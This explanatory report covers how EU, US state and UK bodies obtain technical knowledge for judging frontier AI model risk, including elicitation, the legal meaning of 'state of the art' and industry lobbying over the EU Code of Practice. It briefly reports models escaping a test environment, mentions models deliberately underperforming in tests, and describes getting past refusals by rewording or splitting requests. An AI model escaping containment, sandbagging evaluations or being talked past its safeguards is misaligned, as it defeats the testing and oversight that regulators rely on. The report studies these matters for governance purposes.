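# Where AI Regulators Get Their Technical Knowledge of Model Risk

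## What AI regulators have to judge, and why they depend on others

Laws in the European Union and three US states now give developers, the companies that build and release the most advanced AI models, special duties concerning dangerous capabilities and safeguards. A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping with a biological or cyber attack. A safeguard is a technical or organisational measure meant to prevent that harm, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or watching accounts for signs of misuse.

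A regulator who enforces such a law eventually has to judge whether a particular model is dangerous and whether its safeguards are good enough. Both questions are technical, the answers can change with every new model, and the company under scrutiny holds most of the evidence. So regulators get technical knowledge from government testers, academics, standards committees and, very often, the developers themselves. How far they can rely on that knowledge depends a good deal on who controls it.

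### Who the regulators are

The EU has the most detailed rules. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The heaviest duties apply to "general-purpose models with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Developers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from 2025. Most of the relevant companies have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

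In the United States, state bodies have these duties. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, SB 53, requires developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster found in *New York Amends the RAISE Act* that California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

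These state bodies have a narrower job than the AI Office. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, points out that California sets no substantive standard that a model must meet before release, and that developers write most of the disclosures themselves. Officials there can ask whether a company published a framework and kept to it, but judging whether the framework was any good falls mostly to others. That could change. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory independent verification and on auditors embedded in companies. In November, the state released its next steps on mandatory standards, which the Governor of California's office announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

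Britain is an unusual case. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models and describes itself as the world's largest government team working on AI capabilities and risks. But AISI is not a regulator, so it can tell a developer that a safeguard failed but cannot order the developer to fix it. Transformer's 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* noted that Britain had no law equivalent to the AI Act.

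### What a test can show

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. The results depend heavily on how the tester runs it.

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can break into a computer that runs a common piece of server software. The tester describes the software and asks for a working attack. The model fails, producing only general remarks about the flaws such software tends to have and some code that does not run. The tester then gives the same model a command line, a copy of the software to practise on and fifty attempts, and the model breaks in on the thirty-first. It succeeded in the second test because of better elicitation, which is the effort a tester makes to bring out a model's full ability through better prompts, tools or further training.

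Testing can prove that a model has a capability, but a failed attempt proves only that the testers did not find it with the effort they made. That is awkward for regulators because "our model cannot do this" is the result developers would most like to report and the one readers can least easily check.

Safeguards also complicate testing. If the public version of the model refuses the tester's request, the tester can't tell whether the model lacks the ability to mount the attack or has only been trained to refuse. To measure the capability, the tester needs a version without the refusal training. The tester measures the safeguards by trying to get around the public version's refusals, for example by rewording the request or splitting it into innocent-looking parts. A regulator needs both results because a very capable model may be acceptable with strong safeguards but not with weak ones.

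Someone also has to decide in advance which result is bad enough to require action. This is the risk threshold, and in the EU developers draft their own. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, each signatory describes and justifies a set of "risk tiers" and the protections it would need on reaching each one. But according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), at least one tier must be one that the company's models have not yet reached, and the company must leave a safety margin for weak elicitation, abilities that emerge after testing, and users who get around the safeguards. In the invented example, the threshold might be a break-in without human help, and a sensible margin would treat a model that gets most of the way as having reached the threshold.

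To answer its two questions, the regulator has to judge whether the testers tried hard enough and tested the right version, whether the threshold is in a sensible place, and whether the safeguards would withstand a determined user. The Code often ties the answers to the "state of the art", a legal standard that changes as knowledge advances.

### Why developers know more

Economists speak of information asymmetry when one party knows things that matter to another and can choose how much to reveal. Every regulator has some version of this problem. A food inspector can buy the product in a shop and send it to a laboratory, but much of what a regulator would want to examine about an AI model is never released to the public.

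Developers can train, test and use a model internally before anyone outside knows what it can do, and it is uncertain how far the law applies during that period. According to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the Act generally exempts testing before release, which made enforcement uncertain after OpenAI models escaped from a test environment in July 2026. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised the same doubt in October. The gap is probably narrower for companies that signed the Code, because the *Safety & Security Chapter* covers a model's whole life, including development before it goes on the market.

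Companies also hold the versions of their models without safeguards, which capability tests need. The Code asks signatories to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. But the company still provides that access and, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, publishes the criteria for choosing the evaluators.

Regulators also depend on others for usage data. Once a model is public, the best evidence on whether its safeguards work comes from what people do with it, including attempts at misuse, complaints, and accounts that break the rules. The developer routinely collects all of this, but a regulator gets only what the developer reports and what outsiders notice.

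Finally, developers employ most of the people who know how to run the tests. Transformer found that AI Office job postings in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, while technical staff at top AI companies can easily earn seven figures. The Commission also hires only EU citizens, and there is informal pressure to balance nationalities. AISI can pay above the usual civil service rates and recruits from nearly every country for many technical roles. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025.

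### What the AI Office can demand

Until August 2026 the Commission had to wait for companies to offer access to their models. The Decoder, in *The EU wants to regulate AI*, described a press briefing at which a Commission spokesperson welcomed OpenAI's offer of access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while talks with Anthropic about Claude Mythos had not yet led to such an offer.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to require developers to provide information. *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), in the Official Journal of the European Union, lets the Commission request the documents the Act obliges a developer to keep, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. *Article 92*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, either to check compliance when the documents are insufficient or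 to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The Commission can have outside experts carry out the evaluation on its behalf.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a request for access can cover the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model), its source code and the computers that host it, at any level of access the developer's own employees have. The Commission may also make the developer switch off any logging of what the testers do. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market on a preliminary finding that the developer broke the law. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and the AI Office can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

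On paper this removes much of the asymmetry, but the AI Office prefers to talk to developers first. The European Commission calls its technical compliance dialogues with them the "first tool of choice" and expects, if anything, to intensify them. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The same issue covers an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the Commission to move from information requests to evaluations and, if necessary, to fines and removal from the market.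 The signatories argued that the most demanding duties still rest on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

### Who is there to do the checking

Access to a model's weights is of little use without people who can run the tests. In a 2026 reply to the European Parliament, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, said the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*). Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave a similar count of 36 in late July. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, put the planned expansion at 38 people.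 Politis, in *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, counted 71 people in the safety and compliance units together and expected about 40 more posts to open during 2027, so most of the increase probably still lies ahead.

AISI had around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. That seems to be at least twice as many technical people as in the unit that has a law to enforce, which AISI does not. The comparison is rough, because the AISI figure is more than a year old and "technical staff" and "technical backgrounds" don't mean the same thing.

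The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter anticipated this. In a July 2025 statement issued with the *Safety & Security Chapter*, they called for a safety unit of 100 people and a full AI Act team of 200. They praised the existing staff but said urgent deadlines took up all their time, so it was "nobody's job" to follow frontier AI development. They recommended a foresight unit to do that.

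Some of this has changed. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that the safety unit got its first head, Delescluse, in December 2025, after the post had been vacant since the office opened. By August 2026 the AI Office also had a Lead Scientific Adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, and a channel for whistleblowers, which the chairs had also requested. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the office presented an advisory body with a survey of new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. Someone there evidently now tracks frontier AI, but it is less clear whether this is anyone's main job. The European Commission's list of its new sources of scientific support, in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), does not mention a foresight unit.

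The safety unit has reached roughly 40 of the 100 people. The chairs had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under the systemic-risk rules. If that still holds, there are about three to eight people for each company, and each company may release several models a year. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the supply of qualified independent evaluators as even more limited than the AI Office's own staff.

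### The risk in learning from the industry

A regulator in this position will learn a great deal from the companies it regulates, which raises the second classic problem, regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve, or think like, the industry it oversees. The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account in 1971, arguing that industries seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. In its crude form, officials do favours for an industry that can offer them political support or a well-paid job later.

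Regulators can also be captured without receiving favours. Officials may adopt an industry's ideas about what counts as a serious risk or a reasonable test because no others are available, and because the people who hold them are clever and well informed. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture. It is harder to detect than capture through favours, since everyone involved may be sincere.

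Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it relies on for enforcement, because developers partly decide for themselves what "safe" means, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make developers disclose these decisions without dictating them. The article is an opinion piece, but the Code supports part of the complaint, since signatories do write their own risk tiers. But signatories must also justify those tiers, and a regulator with enough knowledge could reject the justification.

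When regulators seek that knowledge, easing one of the two problems can worsen the other. The chairs advised the Commission to copy AISI, which had recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and had sent people to California to do it. Hiring from the developers is among the quickest ways to reduce the asymmetry, but it also brings in their habits of thought. This need not be bad, as some of those habits are surely correct, and an official who shared none of them could hardly read a test report. It matters more whether the regulator can ever reject a company's answer using evidence or a standard that the company did not supply.

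The main sources on which regulators can draw are:

- workshops and dialogues with developers, including those that produced the Code of Practice
- JTC 21, the joint committee of two European standards bodies that writes technical standards for AI
- government testers, chiefly AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)
- experts whom the European Commission hires or appoints, including the Scientific Panel
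- independent evaluators and academics
- the reports that companies must file about their models and about incidents

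## What "state of the art" means in law, and who decides

A regulator needs a standard for judging a developer's work. The Code's standard, the "state of the art", comes from the EU AI Act. Article 55(1)(a), *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires developers of the most advanced models to "perform model evaluation" with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", which means deliberately attacking the model to find its weaknesses.

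The Act does not define "state of the art", and its requirement that protocols be both standardised and state of the art can be contradictory. By the time enough people have agreed on a protocol for it to become standardised, someone may well have published a better one.

The duty applies to every developer of a model with systemic risk, whether or not it signed the Code of Practice. Developers may rely on the Code until the publication of a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard written at the Commission's request. Developers that follow such a standard are presumed to comply with the duties it covers. A developer that follows neither the Code nor a standard must convince the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. However, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the official edition of the Code's safety chapter,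 warns that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### The Code's definition

The glossary of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is what developers of models with systemic risk accept among themselves, at a given time, as the best way to assess and reduce those risks. The glossary defines "appropriate" more loosely. An appropriate measure is suitable and necessary for its purpose, and it may be best practice, state of the art or something even more innovative.

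The Code requires "at least" the state of the art for:

- the safety framework, in which a developer sets out how it manages systemic risks, and which it must update to stay at that level
- evaluations of the model
- elicitation, including techniques to catch a model that deliberately underperforms in tests
- tests of whether safeguards work, including when someone attacks them
- the methods for working out how a model could lead to harm, and how likely and severe that harm would be
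- the quick benchmarks that help a developer show that a new model is no riskier than an older one

Safeguards are not on this list. They only have to be "appropriate", which includes being robust enough against attack. On a literal reading, a developer could test its model with the newest methods but protect it with conventional ones. A recital narrows this gap by stating that appropriate measures will often have to be state of the art, unless the developer can conclusively rule out the risk with something less advanced. But a recital guides interpretation and is not a commitment.

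### The ladder from the Kalkar decision

Lawyers had to deal with this phrase long before AI. Schmitz (2022), in *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of ‘State of the Art’*, traces the best-known answer to a 1978 decision of the German Constitutional Court on nuclear energy, known as Kalkar. The court placed the state of the art on the middle rung of a ladder with three rungs. Schmitz argues that the ladder also works for EU law on IT security, where legislators use the phrase widely and leave it undefined. The Code's terms fit it fairly well:

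| Rung in German law | What puts a measure there | Nearest term in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | Most practitioners accept it and it has proved itself in use, though better technology may exist | Best practice |
| State of the art | It is at the front of technical development and available for use | State of the art |
| State of science and technology | It reflects the latest scientific knowledge, even if nobody can yet put it into practice | "More innovative" methods beyond the state of the art |

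A new technique starts out as research, becomes state of the art when it reaches the market, and becomes a generally accepted rule as more people adopt it. It may eventually lose recognition altogether, and then nobody should rely on it.

The Code's "forefront of relevant research" probably means the middle rung, although it sounds like the top one. The Code leaves room for methods that go beyond the state of the art, and it would be odd to require companies to use methods that do not work yet.

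For AI tests, the two upper rungs are close together. A new reactor safety valve has to be manufactured and installed before anyone can call it available, but a new way of testing a model is often a paper and some code, which another laboratory may be able to run within days. Few such tests ever "reach the market" in the ordinary sense, so that marker doesn't help much in deciding when research has become state of the art.

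The Commission has also used a more cautious definition. In its request to the European standards bodies for AI standards, quoted in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), it describes the state of the art as based on "consolidated findings" and "accepted as good practice in technology". It says this need not include research that is still experimental. This definition is close to the least demanding level. A test published three months ago could therefore be state of the art under the Code but not under the standardisation request. If a harmonised standard based on the cautious definition ever replaced the Code, the requirement could become less strict.

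*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) criticised a draft of that request as vague "to the point of being circular", because it did not make clear whether standards had to meet the state of the art or determined it. The paper also doubted that "state of the art" called for the highest level of precaution that current technology allows.

### How developers could end up setting their own standard

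A second kind of circularity matters more for the AI Office. When its officials suspect that a company's tests are too weak, the obvious check is to compare them with those of other leading developers. If they all use the same weak method, the method passes, and the industry has set its own standard without anyone breaking a rule. Companies also have little reason to be the first to adopt a stricter test, because once a company publishes one, the AI Office could expect it to run that test every time.

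Schmitz describes a similar arrangement in German IT security, where industry associations can propose standards for their own sectors and a national authority approves them. The associations want the authority to approve what they already consider best practice, and outsiders may never learn how they chose it.

There is some evidence that the Code started from what companies were already doing. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* found relevant passages in the documents of at least five companies for most of the measures in a draft of the safety chapter. ("GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI.) Companies can hardly call such measures impossible, but the measures also require little that is new. And a passage in a company document doesn't prove that the company does what it describes.

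Companies do not fully control the standard they are judged by. If one company tests more rigorously than the rest, the AI Office has a reason to question the others. The Code also defines the state of the art as going beyond what developers accept among themselves, so a company cannot meet it merely by showing that its rivals do the same. These checks are weakest when every company overlooks the same risk and nearly everyone able to notice it works for one of them.

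### The proposal to let outside experts decide

Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) build on that definition in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*. They argue that since best practice is what developers accept, a claim to go beyond it must be validated some other way. They want this done through scientific debate among a wider group, including scholars, civil society and independent experts. Marta Ziosi, one of the 17 authors, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code's safety chapter.

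Anyone could advance the state of the art under this proposal, including a developer. What counts is whether the claim holds up, for example through peer review, independent reproduction or a structured survey of experts, as The Future Society (2026), in its summary under the same title, explains. The memo sets out three criteria for a measure:

- Availability: developers can actually adopt it. It cannot be a mere aspiration.
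- Proportionality: it offers a good balance between effectiveness and burden. Where the risk is high or uncertain, the precautionary principle justifies more demanding measures.
- Verifiability: people other than the developer can check the claims made for it, which requires clear documentation and, for tests, results that others can reproduce.

The process would have three steps. The first is monitoring to find gaps in current methods. Second, anyone with a method that might fill a gap sends the evidence to the AI Office. Third, the AI Office, with help from the Scientific Panel where necessary, assesses the method against the criteria and announces whether the state of the art has changed.

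The results would go into a register of current state-of-the-art measures, with restricted access to sensitive details. The Future Society notes that developers can currently get this kind of news through the Signatory Taskforce, a group for companies that signed the Code. With a register, everyone outside the group could get it too.

This would break the circle in the right place, but outside experts have interests too. Some run evaluations for a living and stand to earn more if a test they know how to run becomes a legal requirement. Peer review can also take longer than the time between model generations, so the AI Office would often have to rely on quicker, less certain validation.

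### How much testing is proportionate

Proportionality is probably the hardest of the three criteria to apply. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) drew on a series of workshops that the AI Office convened. Nine of the paper's 22 authors worked there, though they wrote in a personal capacity.

EU law requires public measures to be suitable, necessary and balanced. Mougan and colleagues apply these requirements to model tests. A suitable test gives useful information about the risk, so it should be realistic, rigorous, specific to that risk and sensitive enough to detect changes in the model's ability. A test is necessary if no less burdensome test would provide as much information. It is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit, given how dangerous the model appears and how much the company can bear.

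They suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to more demanding ones if the results are unclear or worrying. Their examples are three published tests of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. HonestCyberEval points the model to code with a planted flaw, so it is reassuring if the model fails, but only a weak sign of danger if it succeeds. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work, but harder to set up. CyberGym covers many more flaws and appears to be the most expensive. A regulator could require HonestCyberEval first and ask for the others only if there were signs of higher risk.

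They concede that nobody yet has a good method for comparing how informative two tests are, or for weighing the information a test provides against the burden it imposes. Part of the decision will remain a value judgement.

Schmitz and Eder et al. also disagree about where cost belongs. Schmitz treats the state of the art as an objective standard that ignores what a particular company can afford, and considers cost separately, as a reason to let the company do less. Eder et al. make proportionality part of deciding what counts as state of the art. This could shift the burden of argument. Under Schmitz's approach, a company has to explain why it did not use an expensive test. If proportionality is part of the standard itself, someone may first have to show that the test is worth its price.

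### Disputes and secret methods

In the process that Eder and colleagues propose, the AI Office would have to make the final decision when experts disagree about a method. The Scientific Panel could advise on contested claims, and what the memo calls "the expert ecosystem" would supply the evidence. Schmitz saw the same difficulty in the German ladder. The line between its rungs is fluid, and an authority or court that has to draw it gets pulled into arguments between technicians.

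A developer that lost such an argument could go to the EU courts. But Mougan and colleagues point out that regulators have some discretion over complex technical assessments, which a court would be no better placed to redo. A well-reasoned decision by the AI Office would therefore have a fair chance of being upheld, though its small safety unit may not be able to produce many such decisions.

A test is harder to verify when its developer keeps it secret. The developer may have good reasons to do so, since publishing questions about biological weapons could help attackers, and future models might train on the answers. It may also just want to protect a trade secret. Under the Code, a company can help show that its results are reproducible by securely giving the AI Office its data, code and elicitation techniques. The AI Office or experts it trusts can then verify the secret method, if they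 have the time and skill to run it.

Availability is the bigger obstacle. Eder and colleagues would accept partial disclosure where full publication is dangerous, but a rival cannot adopt a method if the undisclosed part is essential. Schmitz raises a similar doubt about security tools that a single vendor offers to its competitors on abusive terms. A secret method may therefore help its owner comply without raising the standard for anyone else.

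### A hypothetical case

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a developer tests a new model on 200 tasks that require finding and exploiting flaws in open-source software. Under the developer's safety framework, a score of 50% would put the model in a dangerous tier, but the developer acts at 40% to leave a safety margin. Its testers use only prompting. The model solves 44 tasks, or 22%, and the developer releases it with light safeguards. The tests take two days and cost €5,000.

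An outside group then trains the same model further on 3,000 solved exercises and repeats the test. The model now solves 124 tasks, or 62%. The training and retest take three weeks and cost €40,000.

The developer's statistics did not show the error. With 200 tasks, a score of 22% has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the upper end is about 28%, well below 40%. The error came from weak elicitation, and adding more tasks of the same kind would only have made the company more confident in the wrong answer.

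Prompting alone was probably not good enough even before the outside group published. The Code lists fine-tuning, or further training, as an example of elicitation, alongside prompting and better tools. Because these are only examples, a company could leave one out if it had a good reason, but it must at least match the elicitation that likely attackers could manage. If anyone can download the model or pay to fine-tune it, an attacker with €40,000 could do what the outside group did. A company that keeps the weights to itself and offers no fine-tuning has a better case for leaving fine-tuning out of its tests, as long as nobody steals the weights.

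The glossary describes elicitation as work to "enhance" a model's capabilities so that testers can measure the full range "that can likely be attained". This definition would count against any objection by the developer that the extra training taught the model a new skill rather than revealing an old one. The objection would succeed only if the training went well beyond what a plausible attacker, or the developer's own later improvements, could achieve.

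The three criteria from Eder and colleagues would then apply as follows.

The availability requirement is easy to meet if the group publishes its recipe, because developers routinely fine-tune models. If the group keeps the 3,000 exercises secret, someone would have to show that a substitute set works about as well.

The extra €35,000 and three weeks look proportionate for a result that moves the model from far below the threshold to far above it, unless a cheaper method could achieve a similar result. Suppose better tools and ten times as many attempts at each task produced a score of 58% for €12,000. The margin of error on each score is about seven points, so the test cannot clearly separate 58% from 62%. If nothing else favoured the extra training, the reasoning of Mougan and colleagues would support the cheaper method.

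To verify the claim, a third team repeats the training and tests the model on 100 new tasks that do not overlap with the exercises. The finding holds up if the model scores 57%. If it scores 25%, the model had probably memorised solutions, and there is no longer a case for changing the standard.

If the claim passes, further training is still not strictly mandatory. Developers of comparable models could no longer defend prompting alone, but they could use another method that works at least as well. For a much weaker model that clearly fails even simplified tasks, a prompting test might still be enough.

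The company must also deal with the model it has already released. Under the Code, developers send the AI Office a Model Report on each model, including their case for why its risks are acceptable. They must update the report if they have reason to believe that case has been materially undermined, and the Code lists a material improvement in evaluation methods as one example. Here, the company would have to redo its assessment and then strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model, since 62% is well over its own limit. Under the Code, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to update the report. For a company's most capable models, an update is generally due every six months anyway.

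### What the AI Office has said so far

As of early December 2026, the AI Office does not appear to have published guidance on how to determine the state of the art, or to have set up a register. In their July 2025 statement, the chairs also asked for regular reviews of the Code, perhaps every two years, and for continuous guidance on how to comply as the technology changes.

Guidance on other parts of the Code has begun to appear. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis of who inside a company should be responsible for systemic risk. It interprets the relevant commitment, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and gives developers a detailed checklist. A similar document on the state of the art would provide much of what Eder and colleagues ask for.

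The AI Office has also reported on a workshop about the qualifications and independence of outside testers, in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The workshop's subject bears on who can credibly validate a method, but not on which methods count as state of the art. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the Signatory Taskforce's July meeting covered how information about real-world use could support risk assessments. Mätzler notes that the formal information requests the AI Office sent in August offer further clues to what it expects.

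For now, each developer makes the first decision about what is state of the art. Signatories must keep a written justification whenever they rely on a method as best practice, state of the art or something more innovative, and must give it to the AI Office if it asks.

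## Workshops with developers: writing and applying the EU Code of Practice

Between September 2024 and July 2025, developers helped shape the Code by commenting on its drafts, alongside hundreds of other organisations, and by meeting its drafters in workshops for developers. Since January 2026, the companies that signed the Code have met the AI Office in a taskforce to discuss how to apply it.

### How the drafting worked

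Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group handled transparency and copyright, and the other three dealt only with the most advanced models. Of those three, Matthias Samwald chaired the group on assessing risks, Yoshua Bengio the group on technical safeguards and Marietje Schaake the group on governance inside companies. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Office selected the thirteen for their expertise, experience and independence, including having no financial interests.

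The timetable in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* shows much the same cycle for each draft. The chairs published a text, the working groups discussed it online, participants commented in writing, developers met the chairs separately, and the chairs rewrote the text.

| Stage | Open to all participants | For developers only |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first draft (14 November 2024) | Consultation with 427 submissions; opening plenary on 30 September | First workshop, 23 October |
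| Between the first and second drafts (19 December 2024) | Working groups; 354 survey responses | Second round of workshops |
| Between the second and third drafts (11 March 2025) | Working groups from 13 January; 336 survey responses; plenary on 27 January | Third round, from 20 January |
| Between the third draft and the final text (10 July 2025) | Working groups from 17 March; plenary on 28 March; survey until 30 March | Fourth round, from 24 March |

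The chairs finished the Code about ten weeks after the AI Act's deadline of 2 May 2025. By the end, the European Commission counted more than 1,400 participants, over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops.

The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) says that the chairs would ask the developers guiding questions, for instance about what the companies had written in the consultation. The discussions were under Chatham House rules, which let people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The AI Office promised to give all the other participants high-level minutes.

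A workshop like this can teach the chairs things they would struggle to learn elsewhere. An engineer who runs evaluations knows how many weeks a test takes, which parts of it break, and whether a proposed rule would make a company test a version of the model that nobody uses. But the chairs had no power to demand the records behind such a claim. If a company said a test would delay every release by two months, the chairs could ask its competitors or an academic, or accept the claim. Competitors are a poor check because they don't want the delay either.

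### The duty to use external evaluators

Under the first draft, which the European Commission published in November 2024, developers would "ensure sufficient independent expert testing" before releasing a model with systemic risk. The AI Office or "appropriate third-party evaluators" could do the testing. In an attached list of open questions, the chairs asked when outside testing might be counterproductive, what makes an evaluator appropriate, and how the Code could allow for "the current immaturity of the industry".

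The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included a separate, detailed commitment on outside assessment, and companies objected to it. In its two-page paper *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, Microsoft complained about having to give evaluators enough time, engineering support and computing power, and "non-restrictive" access to models. It said this went far beyond the "still-evolving norms" of giving selected assessors access under strict conditions. In its *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, Google opposed mandatory third-party risk assessments altogether, arguing that they could expose intellectual property and create bottlenecks.

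Both papers are public because German law makes lobbyists file them. Microsoft sent its paper to the economy ministry on 10 February 2025, as recorded in the Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025). Google sent its paper to the finance ministry a week later, according to the Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025).

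The final Safety & Security Chapter requires qualified independent evaluators to test a model in addition to the developer's own staff, with two exceptions. The first covers a model that is at least as safe as one whose risks a developer has already assessed and found acceptable. The second applies when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator despite looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

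The record doesn't establish that Google's request led to the second exception. Google warned of bottlenecks, which the exception addresses, but the chairs had raised the shortage of evaluators three months earlier, and they credited changes in their drafts to "stakeholders" without saying which ones. Both papers went to German ministries, so they show what the companies wanted from Berlin but not what they told the chairs. The companies also lost the larger argument, since the final Code kept both outside testing and free access for the evaluators.

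The exception leaves much to the developer's discretion. A company that advertises late, offers little money or insists on harsh confidentiality terms may well receive no suitable applications. The AI Office could check for this by asking for the date of the call, the terms, the list of applicants and the reasons each was rejected. It would also need its own view of who is qualified, and it held a workshop on that subject in July 2026.

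### How discrimination left the list of mandatory risks

The chairs also had to decide which risks every developer must assess. The first draft listed six, including "large-scale discrimination". The second listed five and kept discrimination, which covered, for example, biased models making decisions about large numbers of people. The third draft moved it to a list of risks for "potential consideration". The final chapter has four mandatory risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

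The evidence about who asked for the change is better in this case. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a 2025 investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, drew on confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU governments. Both companies asked, in identical wording, for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk, and the next draft made that change.

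It is still an inference that the request caused the change, though a more plausible one than for the evaluators. The chairs had a legal reason to act without any lobbying, because the AI Act defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and a small, old model can discriminate too. In the second draft, they had already listed this specificity among their criteria for choosing risks, along with whether a developer can meaningfully assess the risk in the model itself. Google wanted to tighten the assessment criterion so that the list contained only risks developers can effectively reduce at the level of the model. The chairs had been willing to include some risks that a developer could only assess.

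Civil society groups pushed for stricter requirements. Under the third draft, companies had to examine discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights organisation that took part in the drafting, objected that developers themselves would decide what was foreseeable. The final text eases this problem slightly, since developers must still look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

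Every signatory has to test for cyber offence, so the AI Office will see many cyber tests and can compare them. It may see few tests for discrimination, which would leave it little basis for calling any of them weak.

### The complaint about privileged access

Corporate Europe Observatory also objected to the process. It found that 15 US companies made up nearly half of the organisations on the reported invitation list for the developers' workshops, to which about 350 other organisations had no access. In the open meetings, participants could not unmute themselves and had to submit questions beforehand through an online platform, where others voted on them. Sources told the investigators that the other participants never received the promised minutes of the developers' workshops. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, where officials, according to van der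 Geest, told them that only minor changes were still possible.

The investigators also looked at Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, the consultants who supported the AI Office. All three had ties to large AI developers, as business partners, through a parent company or through paid memberships. Insiders said the consultants summarised some of the written comments for the drafting, a modest task that nonetheless affects what busy chairs notice. A professor of public management whom the investigators consulted said such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. In June 2025 the two groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudswoman about these ties, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

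Access apparently narrowed further near the end of the drafting. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote that a few leading US companies had bilateral meetings with the Commission and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. Nemitz was a director at the Commission until that year, so he was well placed to know, but the article is an opinion piece and cites no documents to support the claim.

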